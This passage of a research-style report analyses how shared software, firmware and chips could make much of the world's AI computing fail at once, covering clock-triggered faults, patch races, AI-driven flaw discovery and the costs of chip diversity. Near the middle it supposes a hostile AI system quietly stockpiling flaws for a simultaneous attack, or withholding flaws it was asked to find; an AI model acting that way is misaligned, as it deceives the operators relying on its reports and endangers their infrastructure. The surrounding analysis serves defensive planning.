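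These measures work well against a file that crashes machines immediately, but less well against a fault that takes weeks to appear or affects a setup missing from the early groups. Customers who delay new patterns also wait longer for protection against the newest attacks.

Microsoft now requires the security companies in its antivirus programme to roll out updates gradually. In July 2025 it gave some of them, including CrowdStrike, a preview of a way to run their security software outside the Windows kernel. It has also added a recovery function that downloads a repair from Microsoft when a computer cannot start. Little of this helps GPU servers running Linux, where no single company can set rules for every supplier of security software.

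### Failures set off by a clock

A shared mistake can also affect many machines at once without an update, because the machines all count time in the same way. In November 2019 the server maker HPE warned that some of its solid-state drives would fail after exactly 32,768 hours of operation, or 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours. In the warning, reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019), HPE said that owners could recover neither the drive nor its data, and that drives put into service together would probably "fail nearly simultaneously".

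Judging by the number, the cause may be a signed 16-bit integer, a common type of counter that can count up to 32,767. Adding one more makes it jump to −32,768, and software that expects a positive number may then fail. The Register (2019) suspected a counter of this kind, although HPE had not confirmed it.

Companies usually protect data by spreading it over several drives, so that no data is lost if one or two fail. This works because drives normally fail at different times. If a company buys the drives and switches them on together, a clock-triggered fault can destroy all the copies within hours.

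In February 2020 a drive supplier told HPE about a second fault, which made drives fail after 40,000 hours of operation, or about four and a half years. According to HPE, other companies had bought affected drives too, but most of HPE's drives would not reach the limit until October 2020 at the earliest. Customers therefore had about eight months to install new firmware. Some owners apparently never installed it. In July 2022 the programmers' discussion site Hacker News went offline for several hours after drives in its main server and its backup server failed on the same day. Both had run for about 40,000 hours, so this fault was probably the cause.

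Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also had a clock-triggered fault. Users reported on Nvidia's public issue tracker that their B200 GPUs stopped responding after about 66 days. The fault was in the GPU's firmware, though some users suspected a counter in the driver. NVIDIA's *Improvements*, a list of repairs for its GB200 systems, describes a crash that occurred after about 67 days in the code that manages NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. It attributes the crash to faulty handling of an overflow, when a counter passes its limit. NVIDIA (2026) dates the GB200 release with the repair to 24 March 2026. A second list, also called *Improvements*, contains the same repair for GB300 systems.

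Google Cloud tells customers who rent B200s to reset the GPUs at least once every 60 days. A reset clears the fault for another two months, so the fault causes a short outage but no lasting damage.

The time of such a failure depends only on when the machine started:

time of failure = time of last start or reset + 67 days

If 10,000 GPUs each failed at random about once every 67 days, about six would fail in a typical hour. If a counter instead made each GPU fail after 67 days of running, and an operator started all 10,000 within one hour, none would fail for 67 days and then all would fail within an hour. Spare GPUs started at the same time would fail too.

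The Blackwell fault may be the most widely shared fault yet found in AI accelerators. If all Blackwell GPUs had it, and sales kept growing as they had in 2025, it was present in about 45% of the world's AI computing power when Nvidia released the GB200 repair. Yet it caused no known worldwide outage. Companies had started their GPUs on different days, and many had reset them for other reasons before they reached the limit. If the start dates were spread evenly and nobody reset anything, about 1.5% of Blackwell GPUs would have stopped each day, or 0.7% of the world's AI computing power.

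That spread is not guaranteed. If an urgent security patch made most operators restart their servers in the same week, any GPUs with such a fault would all reach the limit in the same week about two months later, unless their operators reset them in between. Operators can prevent this by restarting groups of servers on different days.

Restarting machines at different times does not help if the fault is triggered by a date, because they all reach that date at the same time. At the end of 30 June 2012, timekeepers added one second to the world's official time to keep it aligned with the Earth's rotation. A mistake in how the Linux kernel handled the extra second overloaded or froze servers at Reddit, Mozilla, LinkedIn and other companies at the same moment. Google avoided the problem because it had spread the extra second over many hours on its own clocks.

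A firewall does not protect against a clock-triggered fault, because the fault needs no network connection. A staged rollout does not either, unless the company waits longer than the counter takes to reach its limit. A quicker way to find such a fault is to start the counter close to its limit. The Linux kernel does this with one of its counters, which passes the 32-bit limit five minutes after start-up, so that programmers notice a mistake soon after switching on a test machine.

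## Whether one shared stack can be repaired before it is exploited

When many operators share software, its supplier can write one fix for all of them. But each operator still has to install the fix, and attackers can study it to learn about the flaw it repairs. Nvidia released its first fix for the container toolkit after 25 days, but a more complete one took over five months. Since April 2026, AI models have been finding flaws much faster than people repair them.

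### The race after a discovery

A repair often begins when a researcher privately reports a flaw to the vendor. The vendor confirms it and writes a patch. Sometimes it also warns its largest customers under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date. Once the patch is public, operators test and install it. Attackers can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who still runs the old version.

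Researchers conventionally publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report on its programme for using AI to find flaws. This delay gives users time to install the patch, but attackers can study the patch as soon as it is released.

### The incomplete container toolkit fix

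| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | Wiz reported the first container escape to Nvidia |
| 25 or 26 September 2024 | Nvidia released a fix, version 1.16.2 |
| October 2024 | Trend Micro, another security company, was studying the fix |
| 12 February 2025 | A way around the fix became public as a separate flaw, CVE-2025-23359, which version 1.17.4 repairs |
| July 2025 | Nvidia disclosed the second escape that Wiz had found, which affected versions up to 1.17.7 |

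Nvidia acknowledged the report in under 72 hours, according to the technology news site The Stack, but its patch left open another way to exploit the same gap between checking a file and using it. Wiz credits Nvidia's own security team with noticing this. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* says the company's researchers found the problem while reviewing the patch. Both accounts can be true, and an attacker could also have found the problem by reviewing the patch.

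An operator who installed the September fix immediately therefore remained vulnerable for about 139 days. Sharing the software made this worse, because everyone who relied on that fix had the same flaw. According to Trend Micro, even version 1.17.4 is safe only in its default configuration, because an optional compatibility feature brings the flaw back.

Wiz withheld the technical details until February, which may have helped. It says the long embargo gave Nvidia and cloud companies time to act. Wiz had found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and that at some of them an attacker could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by different customers. CISA's April 2025 assessment of the second flaw, reproduced in GCVE (2025), recorded a demonstration attack but no real ones.

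### Early notice for the largest clouds

Under an embargo, telling only a few companies about a flaw can protect a large share of the world's accelerators. If Nvidia's revenue is a fair guide, the five hyperscalers own 55% to 60% of the computing power in Nvidia chips. If all five installed a patch before the flaw became public, only Nvidia chips with other owners could still be vulnerable. Those chips would account for 26% to 29% of the world's AI computing power, so an attacker who relied on the published patch could not reach half of the total through that flaw.

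The hyperscalers can patch their own hosts before a flaw is published, but many customers run their own GPU drivers. Protecting those GPUs before publication would mean telling large customers too, and each additional company told makes a leak more likely. Smaller clouds may get no warning, as happened with Meltdown. Early notice also does not stop an attacker who found the flaw first.

### Management controller patches take longer

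Server makers adapt AMI's MegaRAC firmware to their own machines, so when AMI releases a patch, each maker has to add the fix to its own version, test it on each affected model and publish an update. Operators then have to install that update.

AMI released its fix for CVE-2024-54085 on 11 March 2025. HPE and Lenovo had updates ready when Eclypsium disclosed the flaw a week later, but Asus did not publish its fixes until April. AMI's patch was more than three months old when CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw, and four months old by the deadline NVD lists for federal agencies to act on it.

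An operator that buys servers from several makers has to wait for each of them to release the fix. A hyperscaler that maintains its own controller firmware can skip the server maker, but it needs engineers who can adapt the fix.

### Why GPU operators may wait

Operators cannot replace a GPU driver while programs are using it. They normally drain the server first, assigning it no new jobs and waiting for the current ones to finish. This can take a week if the cluster allows week-long jobs. Google Cloud can move an ordinary virtual machine to another host without stopping it, but has to stop one with GPUs attached.

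Large training jobs are harder to work around because thousands of GPUs work in step, so stopping one server can stop them all. The operator saves the model's state, stops the job, updates and restarts the servers, and resumes from the saved state. Suppose this takes four hours on 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, and a GPU-hour is worth $2. The pause would cost $64,000 in lost computing, about half a percent of the cluster's monthly capacity.

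Operators can accept that for a serious flaw, so the risk of breaking something may be a stronger reason to wait. A new driver has to work with the operator's kernel, container software, communication library and training framework. A small fault could slow a training run or spoil its results without crashing anything. In a note dated 3 September, *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the design software company Dassault Systèmes accepted a driver that repaired Nvidia's July 2025 flaws. The note covered engineers' workstations and virtual desktops, but AI companies have more pieces of software to test together.

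Some operators are unsure whether they need to patch. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, asks whether a driver patch from May 2026 is mandatory for a financial company's Dell GPU servers, which have no outside network connection. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, but an attacker needs local access to exploit it. Dell had told the people responsible for the servers to ask Nvidia, but they had no Nvidia support licence.

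Installing a patch on every machine at once would risk an outage like the one CrowdStrike caused. A staged rollout reduces that risk but leaves the machines patched last open to attack for longer.

### How many machines remain exposed

Figures for computers in general give a rough idea of how quickly flaws are repaired and exploited. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the instances of flaws that attackers were known to be using. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that flaws exploited in 2023 were first attacked an average of five days after a patch was released. GPU clouds may repair flaws faster or slower than the organisations Verizon studied.

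If operators repair half of the remaining vulnerable machines every *h* days, the share still vulnerable *t* days after the patch is 0.5^(t/h).

| Time to patch half the machines | Still vulnerable after 1 day | After 5 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 91% | 61% | 5% |
| 14 days | 95% | 78% | 23% |
| 55 days | 99% | 94% | 69% |

Faster patching helps greatly if an attacker needs a month to exploit a flaw, but much less if the attacker needs only a day, because even an operator that patches half of its machines in a week will have repaired only 9% of them by then. AI could make a large difference by shortening the attacker's work from weeks to hours.

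The NHN Cloud intrusion began 60 days after Nvidia published its September 2026 driver patches. At the slowest rate in the table, 47% of machines would still have been vulnerable by then. It is not known whether the attacker used one of those flaws.

### AI models that find flaws

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The programme gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased AI model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Together the partners maintain much of the software that AI clouds share.

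Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system. Without human guidance, it combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Linux's maintainers repaired those flaws before Anthropic described the attack.

By late May, about 50 Project Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all severities by the end of July.

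Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

VulnCheck, a security company sceptical of the programme, reports that by 2 November Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings in open-source software but only 217 fixes (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not describing security flaws.

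Comparing 37,966 findings with 217 recorded fixes overstates the backlog. Many of the findings are unconfirmed, and by October Anthropic had counted only about 5,500 verified flaws from its open-source scanning. Anthropic's record probably also omits some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to its work, about twice the number of recorded fixes. But even 442 is only about 8% of the verified flaws.

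Companies can repair their own code faster because they don't depend on volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox. According to Anthropic, companies using another of its models repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, most of them in their own code. Nvidia's driver resembles these cases more than it resembles curl, because Nvidia has paid engineers who can change it directly. Linux is in between, since many of its developers work for companies but no single company controls it.

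VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. Most of the flaws may not be useful to criminals, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones in time. One of the two was in Ghost, a publishing system, and the other was in a file-sharing program; neither was in GPU software.

### Whether AI explains Nvidia's long bulletins

Nvidia's driver bulletin in May 2026 covered 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The September bulletin covered 114. Nvidia had access to Mythos Preview by April, so AI is an obvious possible explanation for the increase.

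Other companies also issued more patches. By May, Palo Alto Networks had released more than five times its usual number at once, and Microsoft expected to keep issuing many. Around the time of Nvidia's September bulletin, one version of Google's Chrome browser included 108 security fixes, according to Security NEXT. An industry-wide cause, such as AI tools, would explain this better than a sudden decline in the quality of Nvidia's code.

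But the number of known Nvidia flaws was already rising fast before Glasswing. stack.watch, a website that counts CVEs, lists 34 for Nvidia in 2024, 174 in 2025 and 418 by mid-November 2026. The counts cover all of Nvidia's products, so some of the growth may come from new software or from more people looking for flaws.

AI discovery probably accounts for part of the September total, but nobody has shown how large a part, and Nvidia's public credits are not enough to tell. For earlier flaws, Nvidia mostly credits named people and research teams, though one entry credits Atuin, an automated flaw-finding engine from the Chinese company Tencent, together with several people. A researcher credited by name may also have used AI, and Nvidia does not always credit its own staff.

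### Who gains from faster discovery

Sharing a component looks most useful to defenders if AI can find most of its old flaws. Nvidia can search its driver once and remove the flaws from every later release. With five competing drivers, five companies would have to do the same work, and the smallest might do it badly. Operators can also install any number of repairs at once. The September driver update fixed 98 flaws and required no more restarts than an update that fixed one.

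That update also helps attackers, because it gives them 98 places to look. An attacker who once had time to study only the most promising patch can now use AI to study them all, then attack anyone who hasn't installed them. Hurried repairs can also introduce new mistakes. The Hacker News reports research by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can do this. Patches written without AI can fall short too, as happened with the container toolkit.

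Anthropic has tried to keep its strongest tools away from attackers. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to its models. In tests of Claude Opus 5.5, safeguards blocked every attack task for users without this access but none for users at the middle level, where the model completed 34 of 50. But in May Anthropic expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, so defenders could count on only a temporary head start.

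Attackers who wait for a patch and then target unpatched machines are probably the smaller danger to most of the world's AI chips. The largest owners have security staff, often get early notice and can restart servers quickly in an emergency. The slowest operators may suffer badly, but an attack on them would not reach half of the world's AI computing power unless together they held a very large share of it.

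Defenders cannot start patching a flaw they don't know about, so an attacker who finds one first does not have to use it right away. A hostile AI system could collect several such flaws and wait until it could use them everywhere at once. Repair would begin only when somebody noticed the attack or independently found the same flaws.

In the past, people searching separately for flaws seldom found the same ones. In 2017 RAND researchers estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a private collection of publicly unknown flaws within a year. If that rate still holds, defenders can fix thousands of flaws and leave most of an attacker's collection intact. AI may raise the rate by searching more thoroughly, especially if attackers and defenders use similar models that find the same flaws. A hostile model could lower it if a company relied on that model to search its software and the model withheld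 some of the flaws it found.

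## What more diversity would buy and what it would cost

The leading AI developers increasingly buy or rent several kinds of accelerator, mainly to save money and to get enough chips. This could eventually prevent any flaw confined to Nvidia's products from affecting most of the world's AI computing power. Suppose Nvidia's share of new sales fell from about 65% to 40% while the world's total computing power for AI kept doubling every nine months. Nvidia's share of that total would drop below half after about a year. To affect most of the total, an attacker would then need a second flaw, in another maker's products. Geer and his co-authors wanted the same effect from their 50% cap on any one operating system.

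Buying different chips is only one way to make a simultaneous failure less likely, and most of the others cost less.

| Measure | Condition it weakens | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of accelerator | Presence | One maker's mistake is missing from the other makers' chips | A second set of software and engineers |
| Different driver versions in different zones | Presence | A new mistake is in only some zones | More versions to test and patch |
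| Independent firmware | Presence | One supplier's mistake does not reach every cloud | Engineers to write and maintain it |
| Random memory layout | Speed | An attack that works on one machine may fail on the next | Failed attacks can still crash machines |
| Staged rollout | Speed | Operators can halt a faulty update early | Security patches arrive later |
| Spare capacity kept offline | Reach | Attackers cannot reach disconnected machines | Chips that earn nothing |
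| Stronger isolation | Reach | A customer's program cannot get to other customers' machines | Some lost efficiency |
| Faster patching | Speed | Fewer machines still have the flaw when an attack begins | Interrupted jobs and riskier updates |

### Who buys several kinds of chip

Anthropic has the most varied chip supply of the leading AI developers. Its IPO prospectus, published in October 2026, describes software that assigns jobs to Trainium chips, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs, according to Forlini (*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). The company is expanding its supply of most of these at once. It has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴*, 2026). It has also reserved about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs for 2027 (鲍, *Anthropic自研芯片落子*) and agreed in July to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs (SiliconANGLE,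 *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026).

In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was developing its own chip. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, names Samsung as the reported manufacturer. But Anthropic is also buying more Nvidia computing power. Its deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, are all for Nvidia GPUs.

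OpenAI is still waiting for most of the AMD and Broadcom chips it has ordered. Jalapeño, its first chip with Broadcom, is designed for running finished models. The two companies completed the design in nine months, and Huxiu reports that they planned a small number of prototypes for the end of 2026 and larger numbers between 2027 and 2029. Perloff reports in *Amazon's Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers* that OpenAI has also committed to renting Trainium chips, and that better software has led smaller developers to consider them too.

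Google has long rented out TPUs. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, which helps Google develop them, planned to start selling the chips to outside customers such as Anthropic. Huxiu puts Anthropic's order at $21 billion, rising to $42 billion in 2027. These sales reduce Nvidia's share, but they also put TPUs, and any flaws in them, into data centres that Google does not run. Google and Amazon still buy many Nvidia GPUs because these remain the most popular choice among cloud customers. One industry analyst says Google also bought them because it could not get enough TPUs.

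### Price and supply, with security as a by-product

When Anthropic announced a TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom in April 2026, it said that using several kinds of chip meant it could match each job to the most suitable one, and that customers would get "better performance and greater resilience". In the prospectus, as Forlini describes it, Anthropic's reasons are lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic also warns there that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own need for chips first. OpenAI's main aim with Jalapeño is to make its models cheaper to run.

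A company that can switch chips can also bargain. For this reason, Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, treats the prospectus as an important signal to the chip industry.

"Resilience" could include surviving a flaw in one maker's chips, but neither the April announcement nor Forlini's account of the prospectus mentions such a flaw. The protection is real whatever the motive, but it is less dependable than a deliberate policy would be, because a large price cut by Nvidia could end it. A company that chooses chips on price also has little reason to check whether its two kinds of chip share a management controller or host operating system.

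### What it takes to move work between chips

A trained model is a large file of numbers, which any accelerator with enough memory can hold. The program that uses those numbers is harder to move between types of chip. Developers write most of it in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler translates it for a particular chip. For the most demanding calculations, engineers often tune routines by hand for one chip and have to rewrite them for another. They must also divide the model differently, because the chips differ in how much memory they have and how they are connected. Then they have to test the results, since chips round numbers in slightly different ways and the differences can build up.

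Nvidia makes the tuning harder by obscuring its GPUs' instruction set, the basic commands the chip carries out. Anthropic hired engineers who could reverse-engineer it, its co-founder Tom Brown told Semafor in 2025. Amazon agreed to open up Trainium's instruction set, and Brown called this a key benefit of switching to the chip. Even so, Anthropic says its software for placing jobs on different chips took "years of significant investment to build".

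Each additional type of chip also creates more opportunities for mistakes. In August 2025, a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers caused its model Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A company using only Nvidia chips would not have had this fault, but it did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds.

### Whether a second fleet is a reserve

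If a flaw stopped every Nvidia GPU, the world's other chips could not easily take over the work. They supply about 35% of AI computing power, so they would have to do nearly three times as much, and their owners already keep them busy. In October 2025, for example, Semafor reported that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips. Most served customers, and Anthropic used some for training in the evening but paused it by day, when demand rose.

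A developer can still free up computing power in an emergency by stopping its own research. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Non-Nvidia chips supplied at least 45% of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. If serving customers used about the same share of computing power as it did of spending, those chips could have kept Claude available during a failure of the Nvidia chips, provided research and training stopped. This would have been possible only because Anthropic had already adapted its models to the non-Nvidia chips. A company that began adapting its models after the failure would probably need months.

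Contracts for future chips don't help in an emergency. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it uses several providers, but distinguishes the capacity Anthropic has contracted for from the capacity that is powered and running.

If a flaw disabled Nvidia's chips, most Nvidia customers could not readily switch to TPUs or Trainium chips. Google could keep its own models running because they already run on TPUs.

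### How much a second product helps

Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, measured how often different operating systems contain the same flaw. They used the US government's vulnerability database, which lists the products each flaw affects. After removing unclear entries, they had 2,270 flaws recorded between 1994 and 2011 in 11 server operating systems. They counted the flaws each pair of systems shared.

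| Pair | Flaws in each | Flaws in both | Shared flaws as a part of the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 84% |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 153 and 279 | 57 | 37% |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 31% |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 | 4% |
| Red Hat and Windows Server 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 | 0.5% |

Systems with separate origins shared very few flaws, while systems built from the same code shared many. The pattern also held over time. The researchers used only flaws from before 2010 to choose OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows Server 2003 as a well-matched set of four. Over the next two years, the database recorded about 300 flaws in these systems, and only two affected more than one of them.

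The researchers also looked at a stripped-down server that an attacker could reach only over a network. On such servers, seven flaws in 18 years affected four or more of the 11 systems, and three of the seven gave an attacker high-level control. The most widespread flaw affected six systems. It was in how they handled TCP, the standard method of sending data over the internet, and could let an attacker disrupt a machine but not take it over.

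These results are more encouraging than Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs often failed together. The two do not conflict, because Knight and Leveson gave every programmer the same small problem, while operating systems differ in their whole design. An Nvidia GPU and a TPU, with their separate drivers, are more like Red Hat and Windows than like two students' answers to one exercise. An attacker would usually have to find a new flaw for each, and the first maker might fix its product while the attacker looked for the second flaw.

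The count probably understates how many flaws the Linux systems share. It omitted flaws that the database lists under a kernel's name instead of an operating system's, including many Linux kernel flaws. This would explain why the study found only 25 kernel flaws in Debian but 153 in FreeBSD. The omission matters for AI clouds because the Linux kernel is what they share most widely. Only 1% of the flaws were in drivers, so the study is weak evidence about GPU drivers. Garcia and colleagues add that nobody had confirmed every entry and that researchers examine less popular software less closely. A flaw listed for one system may therefore exist unnoticed in another.

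### Cheaper diversity within one supplier

A cloud that buys only Nvidia GPUs could run one driver branch in some data centres and a different branch in the rest. Garcia and colleagues tested a similar idea on 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat. Of the 136 possible pairs, 85.3% had no recorded flaw in common, though this may overstate how much the releases differ because the database sometimes omits obsolete versions. Nvidia's branches appear to be much more alike, so running two of them protects mainly against new mistakes. A staged rollout offers much of the same protection without requiring the cloud to maintain a second version permanently.

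Random memory layout is already common. Linux, for example, normally loads its kernel at a different address each time a machine starts. Garcia and colleagues describe a stronger version by Roeder and Schneider, who restarted each copy of a program from time to time with a new random layout, so that whatever an attacker had learned about the old layout became useless. Roeder and Schneider built a firewall and a storage service this way. Restarting the driver on a GPU server would interrupt jobs, so operators could not do it often.

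A large cloud can write its own firmware for a server's management controllers, but not for Nvidia's GPUs, which accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Developing parts in-house can also be slow. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, found that Amazon's own network design for GPU servers performed worse than the usual alternatives and delayed Amazon's launches of new Nvidia systems.

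Keeping spare accelerators offline protects them even from a flaw that nobody knows about. The owner has to disconnect the management network too, because a management controller keeps running when the server is off. The spares would contain the same flaw as the other machines, so the owner would have to patch them before connecting them.

The main objection to a reserve is its price. Setting aside 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have taken 1 million H100-equivalents, or about $17 billion of Nvidia B300s. If nobody added to the reserve, its share would halve within nine months as the world's total grew. Owners could store old GPUs instead of scrapping them, which would cost far less but also provide far less computing power.

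### What different chips still share

A company that uses four kinds of accelerator may still run Linux on every server. The accelerators may also share suppliers, despite their different brand names. Broadcom works on both Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño, so a mistake in a circuit that it reuses could appear in both. TSMC makes AMD's GPUs as well as the chips of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. If Samsung makes Anthropic's chip, that will be a rare exception to TSMC's dominance, since Huxiu calls Samsung one of only two companies that can manufacture advanced processors for others. The chip's memory would probably still come from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, which all invested in Anthropic in May 2026.

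Trouble at TSMC would mostly threaten future chips. In August 2018 a variant of the WannaCry worm spread through TSMC's factories from a supplier's infected new machine, and production took about three days to recover. The factory computers were a monoculture, running an old version of Windows without the necessary patch. Deliveries were late, but chips already in data centres kept working. A defect in the chips would be worse, because it could stay hidden until after they were installed.

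Using more kinds of chips can also create a new shared part, the software that assigns jobs to them. If a company uses Trainium chips, TPUs and two makers' GPUs, that software has to be able to start and stop work on all of them. An attacker who took it over could interrupt all of the company's AI computing without finding a flaw in any chip.

A second supplier's chips may be less secure. Nvidia has repaired many flaws in its products partly because many researchers study them. Few outsiders can examine a TPU as closely, because Google kept most of them in its own data centres, and a new chip such as Jalapeño has had no outside scrutiny.

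### The case for isolation and patching instead

Many security specialists would spend the money on keeping attackers out rather than on diversity. The Air Force workshop preferred one well-run system to several, and Wiz's main advice after finding container escapes was to put a stronger barrier between customers.

The costs support them, at least for machines that companies already own. In the earlier illustration, an attack through a driver flaw hit about 7% of the world's AI computing power, and halving any of the four shares behind that figure would halve it. To halve Nvidia's share, companies would have to replace 6.5 million H100-equivalents. Even at $4,400 each, the price of Google's TPU v6e, that would cost about $29 billion before any spending on buildings or software. Clouds could halve the share that an attacker can reach by moving half of the exposed containers into separate virtual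 machines, which would take engineering time and some computing power but few new chips.

This comparison is less favourable to isolation when a company is about to buy new chips anyway. The company then pays only the difference in price between one kind of chip and another, and a large buyer may save money by choosing the cheaper kind.

Isolation and patching also fail in the cases that matter most if the concern is losing most accelerators at once. The isolation barrier can have its own flaws, operators cannot patch a flaw that only the attacker knows, and neither measure does much against a hostile AI system that already runs programs on a developer's accelerators. A second kind of chip limits the damage in all three cases. The case for one is strongest for the few companies that own or rent a large share of the world's accelerators. Small clouds can seldom afford two sets of software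 and would probably gain more from isolation.

### What official bodies recommend

The US standards agency NIST has recommended diversity for computer systems in general. Its 2020 catalogue of security controls includes "heterogeneity", which means using a range of technologies, partly to protect against common-mode failures. But NIST left this control out of its standard sets for federal systems, even the set for systems where a failure would do the most harm, so agencies can choose whether to adopt it.

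Financial regulators have looked more directly at AI. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, warned that banks' use of AI depends on a few suppliers of specialised hardware and cloud services. It asked authorities to monitor this dependence but did not propose a mix of chips. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial companies to assess whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier. It allows them to adopt a multi-supplier strategy but does not require it. A bank could follow such a strategy and still rent from two clouds that both run Nvidia GPUs.
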